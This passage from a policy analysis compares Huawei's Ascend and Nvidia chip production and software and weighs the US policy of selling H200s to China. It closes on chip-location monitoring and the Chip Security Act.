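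Each component matches one that DeepSeek already released for Nvidia's chips. Most of the kernels used to train V4 are written in TileLang, and every TileLang kernel that DeepSeek uses in training now has a fast version for Huawei's Ascend chips. A developer who builds on these libraries should be able to move code between Nvidia and Huawei chips with far less rewriting than before.

DeepSeek reports that the libraries came close to the hardware's limits in several important tests. These tests measured individual operations, but a full training run also loses time to uneven loads, failures and waiting. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026) reports that the two companies have also worked on reducing these losses, using a system of 128 linked Ascend 950s. Huawei expects customers to use its AI systems widely for training in 2027.

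On 1 December, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software it uses to run V4.1 Flash, one of its smaller models, on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips for customers. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that, over two hours of normal operation, the average request contained about 98,000 tokens, the first token of the answer typically arrived after 277 milliseconds, and each user then received about 138 tokens per second.

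This service is fast, but the figures don't show the chips' utilisation. The service had already processed most of the input in earlier requests and stored the results, so the short wait is little evidence of how quickly an Ascend reads new text. Calculating the output per chip would also require the number of chips and users. Chu (2026) reports in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, an article in the state-run Global Times, that DeepSeek says its own operations have proved that Ascend can run finished models to the highest standards.

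Other companies can use DeepInfer for free, and it also runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It removes much of the work of switching chips for Chinese developers whose models resemble DeepSeek's.

DeepSeek is still short of chips. In a leaked transcript of a July 2026 investor meeting, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly put the company's allocation from Huawei at about 16,000 chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to computing power its biggest constraint.

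### How many chips Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Huawei would produce 1.5 million Ascend chips that year and Nvidia 5.9 million. The gap is much larger in H100-equivalents, with 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, because the Ascend 950 has about half the peak speed of Nvidia's 2022 chip, the H100. Nvidia's current B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950 in 4-bit arithmetic.

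High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main limit on Huawei's production. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of it before American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. The estimate for this year depends on where the memory comes from:

| Chip | Memory | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | A slower type that is probably not HBM | 750,000 |
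| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 240,000 of these chips use Chinese HBM. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output would stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

Software does help with the memory shortage in one way, by splitting work between chips. Huawei designed the 950PR for reading prompts, which it can do well without HBM if software sends the writing of answers to other chips. Half of Huawei's production this year therefore relies on software that splits the work well, a task AMD also found difficult.

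McGuire made similar estimates after the American government decided in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. On his most generous assumptions, Huawei would produce about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. For 2025 he assumed Huawei would make 800,000 Ascend chips, double the highest public estimate at the time, and Epoch AI now thinks it made about that many. So Huawei seems to have made more chips than most analysts expected, but it has not gained on Nvidia, whose chips are improving faster.

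### What equal software would add

These estimates and the measured utilisation of Ascend chips are enough to calculate the effect of better software. Published utilisation results for Nvidia's chips range from about 20 to 56 per cent. At an illustrative 40 per cent, Nvidia's production for 2026 would do as much work as 9.2 million H100s at full speed. The next table compares this with Huawei's production.

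| Ascend utilisation | Huawei's usable compute (H100s at full speed) | Nvidia's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 18.9% (Pangu Ultra MoE before tuning) | 170,000 | 55 times |
| 30% (Pangu Ultra MoE after tuning) | 260,000 | 35 times |
| 40% (same as Nvidia) | 350,000 | 26 times |
| 100% (impossible in practice) | 880,000 | 10 times |

Software as good as Nvidia's would cut Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable compute from about 35 times to 26. Huawei's customers would see a large gain, equal to another 500,000 Ascend chips at the old utilisation, but Huawei's usable compute would rise only from about 3 to 4 per cent of Nvidia's. If Nvidia's chips actually run at 56 per cent utilisation, its lead today is about 49 times, and equal software would again reduce it to 26.

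The calculation is rough. Huawei measured the 30 per cent in training, apparently on older chips, and many of this year's chips will run models for customers instead. Nvidia's software will also improve. The calculation compares only Huawei and Nvidia, but Nvidia sells to the whole world, and the United States also has Google's TPUs and other chips. These problems are unlikely to change the main result, because the hardware gap is 26 times and the software gap only about 1.3 times.

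### Other Chinese chips and smuggled Nvidia chips

Huawei is not China's only maker of AI chips. Cunningham cites estimates that Cambricon shipped 142,000 in 2025 and that Iluvatar CoreX had delivered about 52,000 by the middle of that year. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese AI compute production at about 80 per cent. If that holds for 2026, all Chinese makers together will produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and Nvidia's output on paper will be 21 times theirs, compared with 26 times Huawei's alone. The other Chinese makers also compete with Huawei for the same Chinese HBM.

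Software matters in a different way here, because these chips differ in their software, number formats and connections. Companies can give each kind of chip separate jobs, but there is little public evidence of anyone training one large model across several makers' chips. *HAPMoE* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that measures how fast each kind of chip runs and gives the slower ones fewer of the model's layers. On mixed clusters, training ran up to 3.2 times as fast with this planner as with other planning methods. Such tools could help China use its chips more fully, but the total computing power would still be small.

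Smuggled Nvidia chips, which need no porting, probably add more usable compute than better software does. In *No Red Flags*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. They rely partly on private data, but public trade statistics also suggest that many restricted chips reach China. The value of servers that China records as imports from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records as exports to China. China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it ships them, so servers that travel through a third country appear as trade between the two only in China's figures. Some of these are ordinary servers, which are legal. But those coming through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, a price only AI servers reach. Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion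 worth in 2026.

Sastry and colleagues' example implies 1.25 kilowatts per chip, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.2 million H100s. The number of chips would be lower if the 1.5-gigawatt estimate includes cooling, but newer chips do more work per watt. At 40 per cent utilisation, 1.2 million H100s would provide 480,000 H100s' worth of usable compute, nearly twice as much as Huawei's entire 2026 production at 30 per cent. Raising the utilisation of Huawei's Ascend chips to 40 per cent would add only about 90,000 H100s' worth. The comparison somewhat overstates smuggling's contribution, because the smuggled chips have built up over several years, while Huawei's figure covers only 2026.

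Looser export licensing could add even more. McGuire calculates that three million H200s, exported legally in one year, would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically in any year before 2028 or 2029.

Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips abroad, a practice restricted by the American rule of November 2026. According to Nanos and colleagues, some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, but Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from China. If the rule works, more developers will have to use Ascend chips, so they will have a stronger reason to improve the software and will compete for the same limited number of chips.

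### Larger clusters and lighter work

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips so that they work almost like one machine, and Huawei plans a system of 8,192 for the end of 2026. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips, but each can exchange data with any other at full speed. In Huawei's larger system, distant chips share connections, so software must assign the tasks that exchange the most data to chips that are close together. Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best on large systems, but notes that Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge the 8,192-chip one.

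Combining chips into a larger system doesn't increase the number of chips Huawei has made. It can raise utilisation, but the table above shows that even perfect utilisation would achieve little. McGuire expects, on his most generous assumptions, that Huawei will have made about 600 of the 8,192-chip systems by 2027, compared with almost 300,000 Nvidia racks.

The gap is smaller for running trained models, because generating answers depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's GB300 does the work of about three Ascend 950DTs when serving users and eight to ten in training. The GB300's specified arithmetic speed is about five times the 950DT's. If these estimates are right, weaker software, slower connections and more frequent failures make the training gap up to twice as large as the difference in specified speed. Better software could remove some of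 this additional gap, but not the fivefold difference in the chips' arithmetic speed.

Epoch AI finds a similar pattern in total production. If Huawei uses only Chinese HBM, Nvidia will produce about 100 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2028, but only 32 times as much memory bandwidth.

Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Ascend chips could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if they mostly ran DeepSeek's V4 Flash, allowing for downtime and uneven demand. DeepSeek's paying customers probably use 3 to 10 trillion a day, so a fleet that is tiny by American standards may be enough to serve them if the software works well. Governments can't rely on export controls to prevent this kind of use.

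### When software would decide

Nvidia's lead in usable compute is the hardware gap multiplied by the utilisation gap, or about 26 × 1.3. Software would matter more than hardware only if Ascend's utilisation fell below about 1.5 per cent, with Nvidia's at 40 per cent, or if Huawei made about 17 million H100-equivalents a year, some twenty times its output for 2026. Utilisation can briefly be that low when a new model first runs on a poorly supported chip, as AMD's experience with DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows. It is also that low when a training run fails altogether, as R2's did.

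Chinese memory production should grow quickly after 2026, but software won't necessarily become the main problem. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM over Huawei's Chinese supply to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte will rise from 2.7 to 9 times Huawei's, because Huawei's factories can't make transistors as small. Nvidia's total advantage in computing power over Huawei chips with Chinese HBM therefore falls only from about 200 times to 100.

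Even in an optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, roughly a seventh of what Nvidia should produce in 2028. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until then. The longer report they summarise puts the lag in chip performance at three to four years. These forecasts could be wrong, especially if China develops advanced lithography sooner than expected or smuggles far more high-bandwidth memory. But even with ten times as much of that memory as its Chinese supply in 2028, Huawei's output would be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

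National totals can hide a more important case, a single very large training run. A run the size of Grok 4's would take 100 days on 145,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. At Ascend's 30 per cent utilisation, finishing in the same time would take about 193,000 H100-equivalents. That is roughly 300,000 Ascend chips, or about two-fifths of those with HBM that Huawei is making this year. The Chinese government could in principle direct that many chips to one developer, but this would leave far fewer for everyone else.

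The developer would then have enough hardware, and the run's success would depend on software. The software would have to keep 300,000 chips, six times as many as Meituan used, working together for more than three months. The developer would also need chips for experiments, because the final run may account for a fifth or less of the computation that goes into a model, by Cunningham's estimate. Better software could raise utilisation to 40 per cent, and the final run would then need only about 220,000 chips. For a government that wants to prevent one such model, rather than limit how much AI China can use overall, poor Ascend software is still a real barrier, but DeepSeek and Huawei are improving that software.

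## Selling chips to keep developers dependent

Most American chip rules would work much the same way without CUDA, but one policy openly relies on it. Its supporters want to sell China good chips, though not the best ones, so that Chinese developers keep writing software for American hardware. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said on CNBC in July 2025 that the government wanted to sell China enough chips for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning American chips and the software written for them.

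### The H20 and H200 decisions

Lutnick was defending a reversal of policy. In April 2025 the government had required a licence to sell China the H20, the slower chip that Nvidia designed for that market, which halted sales. In July it promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. Lutnick called the H20 Nvidia's fourth-best chip.

The Chinese government did not welcome the offer. *Huawei Unveils Three-Year AI Chip Roadmap as Nvidia Faces Setbacks in China* (Zhang and Jia, 2025) reports that regulators summoned Nvidia in July over security concerns about the H20, and that cloud companies such as Tencent then lost interest in the chip. According to the Financial Times, senior Chinese officials had found Lutnick's remark insulting. In October Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's forecasts assumed no sales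 in China (Fortune, 2025). He called the American absence from that market a mistake.

In December 2025 President Trump offered China the H200, a chip with more than six times the H20's processing power. Approved Chinese customers could buy it if the United States received 25 per cent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The government collects this money as a tariff, so the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, enter the United States before they go to China. BIS issued its new licensing rule in January 2026.

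This time the Chinese government let in a few chips. In mid-July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). Chinese officials had just told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers, and each company had to state how many it wanted and why (The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026)). The first deliveries came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China.

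By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while the Chinese government withheld approval for large-scale imports (AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026)). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping the chips, without explaining why or saying whether the halt was permanent. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the company's chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace".

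Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these licensed products to China in the quarter to 25 October, compared with the roughly $91 billion in total revenue it had expected for the previous quarter. The policy has therefore never had a large-scale trial, and American politicians may not allow one. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, chairman Tim Scott said that if advanced chips are going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

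### The case for selling

The argument for creating dependence has four steps:

1. Developers tend to stay with the chips their software runs on.
2. Selling them American chips keeps them there.
3. Their dependence slows Chinese chip makers or gives the United States leverage over China.
4. That gain is worth more than the computing power the chips give China.

Huang defended a version of this in April 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Unlike Lutnick, he talked about standards rather than addiction. China produces more open models than any other country, and Huang wants them to run best on American chips when people in India, Africa or the Middle East download them. He would still give American companies the newest chips first. Nvidia would earn billions from the sales, but his arguments still need an answer.

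### Why developers stay

Huang says Nvidia had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the export controls (AP's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026)). He compares Nvidia to the x86 and Arm processor designs, which have kept their customers for decades because so much software exists for them. Patel objected that Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China for years without locking anyone in, and that Chinese carmakers and phone makers now dominate. Huang answered that a driver can easily change brands, but moving software takes "an enormous amount of time and energy".

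Patel's better objection was that American AI companies already use several kinds of chip. Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Huang replied that this takes a lot of work, which was true of most efforts to move software to another kind of chip when he said it. But the companies that have the resources to do this work are also the ones whose dependence would matter most, in both China and the United States.

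The 95 per cent figure shows that Chinese developers preferred Nvidia's chips when they could get them, but not that they were unable to leave. The brokerage firm Bernstein estimates that Nvidia's share had fallen to about 40 per cent by 2025, roughly level with Huawei's, and forecasts 8 per cent for 2026. That fall doesn't prove that developers were free to leave, because governments cut off the supply and few customers left by choice. "In the absence of a better choice, you'll take the only choice you have," Huang told Patel. If he is right, developers stay with Nvidia only as long as they can buy its chips.

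Chinese companies still want the H200, and Li (2026), in *China's Nvidia H200 pivot reveals why CUDA still rules AI*, credits Nvidia's software for that. But the H200 is also better hardware, and McGuire points out that Huawei's own published plans include nothing more powerful before the end of 2027. Patel said Chinese customers want Nvidia's chips because they provide more computing power, while Huang said the chips are better "because it's easier to program" them. Sales figures can't show which reason matters more, since anyone who buys an H200 gets both. Smuggling, which Huang told senators he believes is happening, can't show this either (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

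### Selling into a shortage

Eric Xu (Xu Zhijun), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, agrees with Huang about how developers become attached to a platform. "Software ecosystems are built by use," he said in September 2025, comparing the effect to customers' loyalty to Apple's iOS. He admitted that Huawei's CANN is hard to learn, but expected engineers to switch eventually if they could no longer get Nvidia's chips. Because the two men have opposite commercial interests, their agreement is some evidence that they are right. Engineers who use CANN every day find its faults and write the missing kernels, work that engineers with H200s may leave to someone else.

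This hurts Huawei only if the H200s replace Ascend chips, which depends on whether China has enough chips. Suppose Chinese companies want 100 units of computing power and Nvidia offers 40. They prefer Nvidia's chips but will take Huawei's if Nvidia's run out.

| | Chinese chips scarce | Chinese chips plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei can supply | 30 | 100 |
| China's total without Nvidia | 30 | 100 |
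| China's total with Nvidia | 70 | 100 |
| Huawei's sales with Nvidia in the market | 30 | 60 |

When Chinese chips are scarce, Huawei sells everything it makes with or without competition from Nvidia, and Nvidia's sales more than double China's computing power. When Chinese chips are plentiful, Nvidia takes 40 per cent of Huawei's sales and China gains no computing power. The case for selling is much stronger if China has plenty of chips, and Huang told Patel that it does. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, accuses him of inconsistency for arguing that sales would barely affect China's access to computing power yet would decide whether it stays on CUDA. Both claims could be true if Chinese chips were plentiful, but in June 2026 demand in China still exceeded supply, according to an industry analyst quoted by AP, and Huawei's production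 is tiny compared with Nvidia's.

The sales could still hurt Huawei during a shortage by taking away its most useful customers. A bank that runs a small model on Ascend chips pays Huawei as much per chip as DeepSeek does, but DeepSeek finds more faults and writes better kernels. If the leading developers did all their training on H200s, Huawei would sell just as many chips, but its training software would improve more slowly. ByteDance and Tencent had already planned to divide their work this way.

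DeepSeek's behaviour is some evidence against this. Officials told it in July that it could buy H200s, and it published its libraries for Ascend at the end of September. It may have received few or no H200s by then, so the case doesn't show what it would do with a hundred thousand of them. But a company whose supply has been cut off before has good reason to keep working on the alternative.

Developers who stay on CUDA can still switch to Chinese chips. Cambricon, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and Baidu-backed Kunlun all sell AI chips compatible with CUDA, according to Zhang and Jia. Every Chinese engineer who learns CUDA on an H200 is a potential customer for them. A supply of H200s would hurt Huawei, which built a separate platform, more than it would hurt these smaller companies.

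### Slowing rivals and gaining leverage

Supporters of sales expect dependence to help the United States in two ways. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time of the H20 decision, argued that Nvidia's sales would deny Huawei a huge home market whose profits could fund its expansion abroad. This argument works only if Nvidia takes sales from Huawei, which also requires Chinese chips to be plentiful. At the moment, more H200s would probably lower the prices Huawei can charge but leave few of its chips unsold.

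If Chinese companies relied on a steady supply of H200s, the American government could also demand concessions in return for continuing the sales. But H200s already in China would keep working after a cut-off, so the government could threaten to withhold only future chips and software updates. That threat would be weak if Huawei could fill the orders by then.

Cutting off chip supplies also weakens the threat of doing it again. Chinese companies lost access to the H20 in April 2025. They regained it in July, but their own government then discouraged them from buying it. Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 in November 2026. After these interruptions, a careful buyer will keep a second supplier even if its chips are worse. Sales create leverage only if Chinese companies trust the supply enough to depend on it while still fearing they could lose it.

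The Chinese government also decides how many chips come in. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) cites analysts who think the government approved some H200s in July to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency. If they are right, it can let in American chips when Chinese developers are short of chips and shut them out as Huawei's output grows, which would give China the computing power without much of the dependence.

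In December 2025, McGuire thought instead that China had almost certainly refused the H20 as a negotiating tactic, to get permission to buy a better chip, because its companies needed any chips they could get. The United States then offered a much better one, and China restricted that too. China may be holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, but two refusals in a row fit a policy of self-sufficiency at least as well as a bargaining tactic.

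### The computing power handed over

McGuire estimates that selling China three million H200s would give it computing power equal to about 9 per cent of what he expected Nvidia to produce in 2026. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance shared the chips equally, each would get 750,000, enough for a data centre nearly three times as powerful as the largest one operating when he wrote. He also thinks Chinese cloud companies could then build data centres abroad and compete with American cloud companies.

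The actual numbers are smaller but still large for China. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong have about two-thirds of the peak computing power of Huawei's estimated production for 2026. If they ran at 40 per cent utilisation and Huawei's chips ran at 30 per cent, they would do about nine-tenths as much work as that estimated output. The Chinese government is giving up a lot of computing power by leaving them there, which suggests that it takes the risk of dependence seriously.

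Huang replies that China already has enough chips for the uses that worry Americans, and that it can make up for slow chips by connecting more of them, since it has plenty of electricity. He told Patel that the computing power used to train Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model that found thousands of serious software flaws, was "fairly mundane" and abundant in China. Patel answered that no single threshold matters. With more computing power, a developer can train a better model and run more copies of it, and a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. The available production estimates support Patel about the number of chips, but Huang may still be right that China could assemble enough for one such model.

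His other reply is that the United States has a hundred times as much computing power as any other country, so it would stay ahead even if Nvidia sold some chips to China. This is a stronger argument, although the figure is probably too high. How much harm the sales would do then depends on what the controls are for. A few hundred thousand H200s make little difference if the aim is to keep American companies in front, but they could matter a lot if the aim is to delay the day when Chinese developers can build and widely use a particular dangerous capability. Patel noted that Anthropic had used its lead to let American companies repair their software before it released Mythos more widely; a shorter lead would leave less time for such repairs.

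### Do controls create a rival ecosystem?

People who favour sales often add that refusing to sell is self-defeating, because a country that can't buy American chips will build its own industry. Huang says the controls "accelerated their chip industry" and forced Chinese AI developers to concentrate on Chinese designs. Sastry and colleagues warn of the same danger, although they support compute governance. *How US export curbs are forcing China to redesign its AI chip* (Cao, 2026) describes chip makers struggling to build a self-reliant industry under pressure from the controls, some with GPUs and others with more specialised chips.

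Dean Ball, who wrote *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, thinks the export controls worked reasonably well at first and may have been worthwhile. But he believes they led China to invest even more in designing and making chips, and that new measures, such as tracking devices built into chips, would give it more reason to do so. He also points out that buyers found ways around the narrow early controls, so the American government kept widening them, until by January 2025 it was trying to regulate large data centres almost everywhere. Each extension gives more countries a reason to want chips from other suppliers.

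One reply is that China would have developed its own AI chips even without the export controls. Huawei launched its first Ascend chips in 2018, before the United States put it on the Entity List and four years before the general controls on AI chips. China's government has also restricted the H20 and H200, promoting domestic chips even when it could have American ones. These restrictions are weaker evidence, because by 2025 Chinese officials had already learned from the controls that American supply could stop at any time. Nobody can know how they would have treated the H200 without that experience.

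McGuire replies that the restrictions on chipmaking machines are holding China back, not a lack of effort. Huawei's plans showed that its main chips for 2026 would have less processing power than their predecessor, the 910C, and he expected Nvidia's best chip to go from five times the performance of Huawei's best to seventeen times by late 2027. If he is right, the chip controls made China try harder, but the machine controls kept most of that effort from producing competitive hardware. Bernstein's forecast that Huawei will have half of the Chinese market in 2026 is consistent with this, because that market has too few chips.

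Unlike advanced chipmaking, software development doesn't depend on lithography machines. Since 2025 Huawei has opened up much of CANN, and DeepSeek has written fast Ascend versions of its main kernels. Both had strong reasons to do so because good American chips were hard to get. The claim that controls create a rival ecosystem is therefore more convincing for software than for chips. But even in software, the controls may only have brought forward work that Huawei would have done later. Ball himself calls an alternative ecosystem inevitable. If he is right, selling or withholding chips mainly affects when it arrives. A delay of a few years could still be valuable to someone who, like Patel, thinks the next few years of AI are critical.

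### When switching gets cheaper

Cheaper porting reduces what the United States gains from selling chips to China. In the earlier example of a company that buys 10,000 chips, Nvidia could charge about 36 per cent more than its rival for equally fast chips before the company would switch, but only about 20 per cent more once an AI system can do the port. Each H200 sold to China would then do less to keep developers dependent on Nvidia, while providing as much computing power as before. This change may come more slowly in China, because the best-known AI-written port was to AMD's chips, and Ascend chips differ from Nvidia's more than AMD's do.

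Refusing to sell chips would also do less to hold back Chinese software, because Chinese developers would lose less time and speed in moving their programs to Ascend. It would still limit how much computing power China has.

The danger of losing China for good also shrinks if programs can move easily between chips, because those that move from Nvidia to Huawei can also move back. Huang fears that if developers move to Huawei, their models will run best on its chips and the rest of the world will follow. But Patel said that Nvidia's engineers could surely optimise a Chinese model for their own chips. DeepSeek optimised its V4 models for Ascend, and within about a month of their release the largest was running far faster on Nvidia's B200 than on AMD's competing chip. A future American government that wanted to sell to China again would find it easier to win customers back, if American chips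 were still better and the Chinese government let them in.

A small supply of H200s might even make it easier to leave Nvidia. Engineers could use the chips to check the results of a program ported to Ascend, much as Meta checked its AMD training runs against Nvidia's chips. Several Chinese internet companies have each received roughly 10,000 H200s, which is too few to train a leading model quickly but more than enough for such checks.

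## Monitoring chips when there is more than one vendor

A government that allows chip sales may still want to know where the chips go, who uses them and for what. Nvidia has software that can report where its chips are, but that software can't report on a program that has moved to another maker's chips. The more a government relies on Nvidia for monitoring, the more monitoring it loses when programs move.

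### Four places to monitor a chip

In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring AI hardware and enforcing rules on it, on a scale from currently deployable to speculative. The main monitoring methods work at four places:

| Place | What it can observe | Does it work on every maker's chips? | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and firmware | Operations performed, location, tampering | Only if each maker builds it in | Mostly research |
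| Maker's driver and management software | Location and activity of each chip | No, each maker needs its own | Nvidia's is in use |
| Cloud provider | Customer, type and number of chips, hours, network traffic | Yes | Partly in use |
| Building | Electricity, heat, whatever inspectors find | Yes | Technically ready |

These methods depend on who made the chip, not on whether the program uses CUDA. A tool inside CUDA's libraries could record which kernels a customer runs, but none of the 20 mechanisms works that way.

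Nvidia's H100 already has counters for its operations, its memory accesses and the data it exchanges with other chips. They count a Triton program's operations the same way as a CUDA program's. Adapting them would be the cheapest way to meter a chip's use, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, so they offer little assurance if the owner doesn't cooperate. A more ambitious proposal would spread 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each with an allowance of computation that an authority has to renew. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up half a per cent of the H100's 80 billion. Nobody has published a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them.

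Management software is much further along. Programs on Nvidia's data-centre chips go through Nvidia's driver, whatever language they were written in, so Nvidia's tools can report on all of them. If a developer converts a CUDA program to HIP and runs it on an AMD chip, it goes through AMD's driver instead, and Nvidia's tools can't report on it.

Cloud providers record which chips each customer rents, for how long and how the chips are connected, because they need this information for billing. They can also check who the customer is and who owns it, and the American rule on remote access now gives foreign data centres a strong reason to do so. Software can estimate what a customer is doing without reading any code. Ansari reports that classifiers identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, using signs such as power use, network traffic and memory activity. The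 classifiers would probably need retraining for a new make of chip, because the same model can produce different patterns on different hardware. Nobody has systematically tested them on customers who don't cooperate.

An electricity meter or a thermal image can reveal heavy computing in a building, whatever chips it uses. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, an average of 150 kilowatts. The cluster of 20,000 H100s in Sastry and colleagues' example draws more than 160 times as much. Inspectors can't tell AI training from, say, a climate simulation by electricity use alone. They can learn more by going inside. Ansari finds no technical obstacle to inspections, although they take a lot of labour.

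Most monitoring methods that are ready today work on any chip, while most that depend on the chip's maker are still proposals. Location verification is the main exception.

### Location verification

Location verification works because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted computer, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the answer after 2 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 600 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 300 kilometres. It can't be in Beijing, because a round trip from Singapore to Beijing takes at least 30 milliseconds.

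A slow answer proves much less, since the network may have been busy. The system therefore needs servers in many places, so that most chips are close to one. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen would be enough and that setting up and running the system would cost less than $1 million over several years. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for location verification, says the method can place a chip within about 50 miles and needs only a software update. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Either level of accuracy is usually enough to identify the country, though not always near a border.

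Nvidia announced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 and presented it as a way for customers to monitor their chips' performance across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in but wouldn't say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software combines server data with measurements of signal delay and covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is about 2 per cent of the number that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce this year.

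On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, but gave no start date. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia now describes the tool as a way to "help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion". Nvidia also announced a compliance chief who will report to Huang and the board, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

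Seven months earlier, Ansari had rated software-based location tracking as near-term. Nvidia's tool shows that this tracking is now practical for customers who cooperate. Versions with strong tamper protection, which would need hardware changes, still require research.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some way of tracking advanced AI chips that leave the country, whoever designed them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the bill's supporters want this because BIS has too few resources to follow smuggled chips through many companies and countries.

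Lawmakers, including Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist who has designed chips, introduced the bill in May 2025. Reuters reported that Foster had originally also planned to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account.

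The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March, as it announced in House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). In June, Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). It gives the Commerce Department a year to require a mechanism that reliably shows whether an exported chip has gone illegally to a restricted country. Commerce could choose among these options, and could set different requirements for different regions and companies:

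- regular audits or inventories at the customer's site
- regular statements from an American or otherwise reliable company that it still controls all its chips
- location checks by landmark servers
- any other method that Commerce considers convincing

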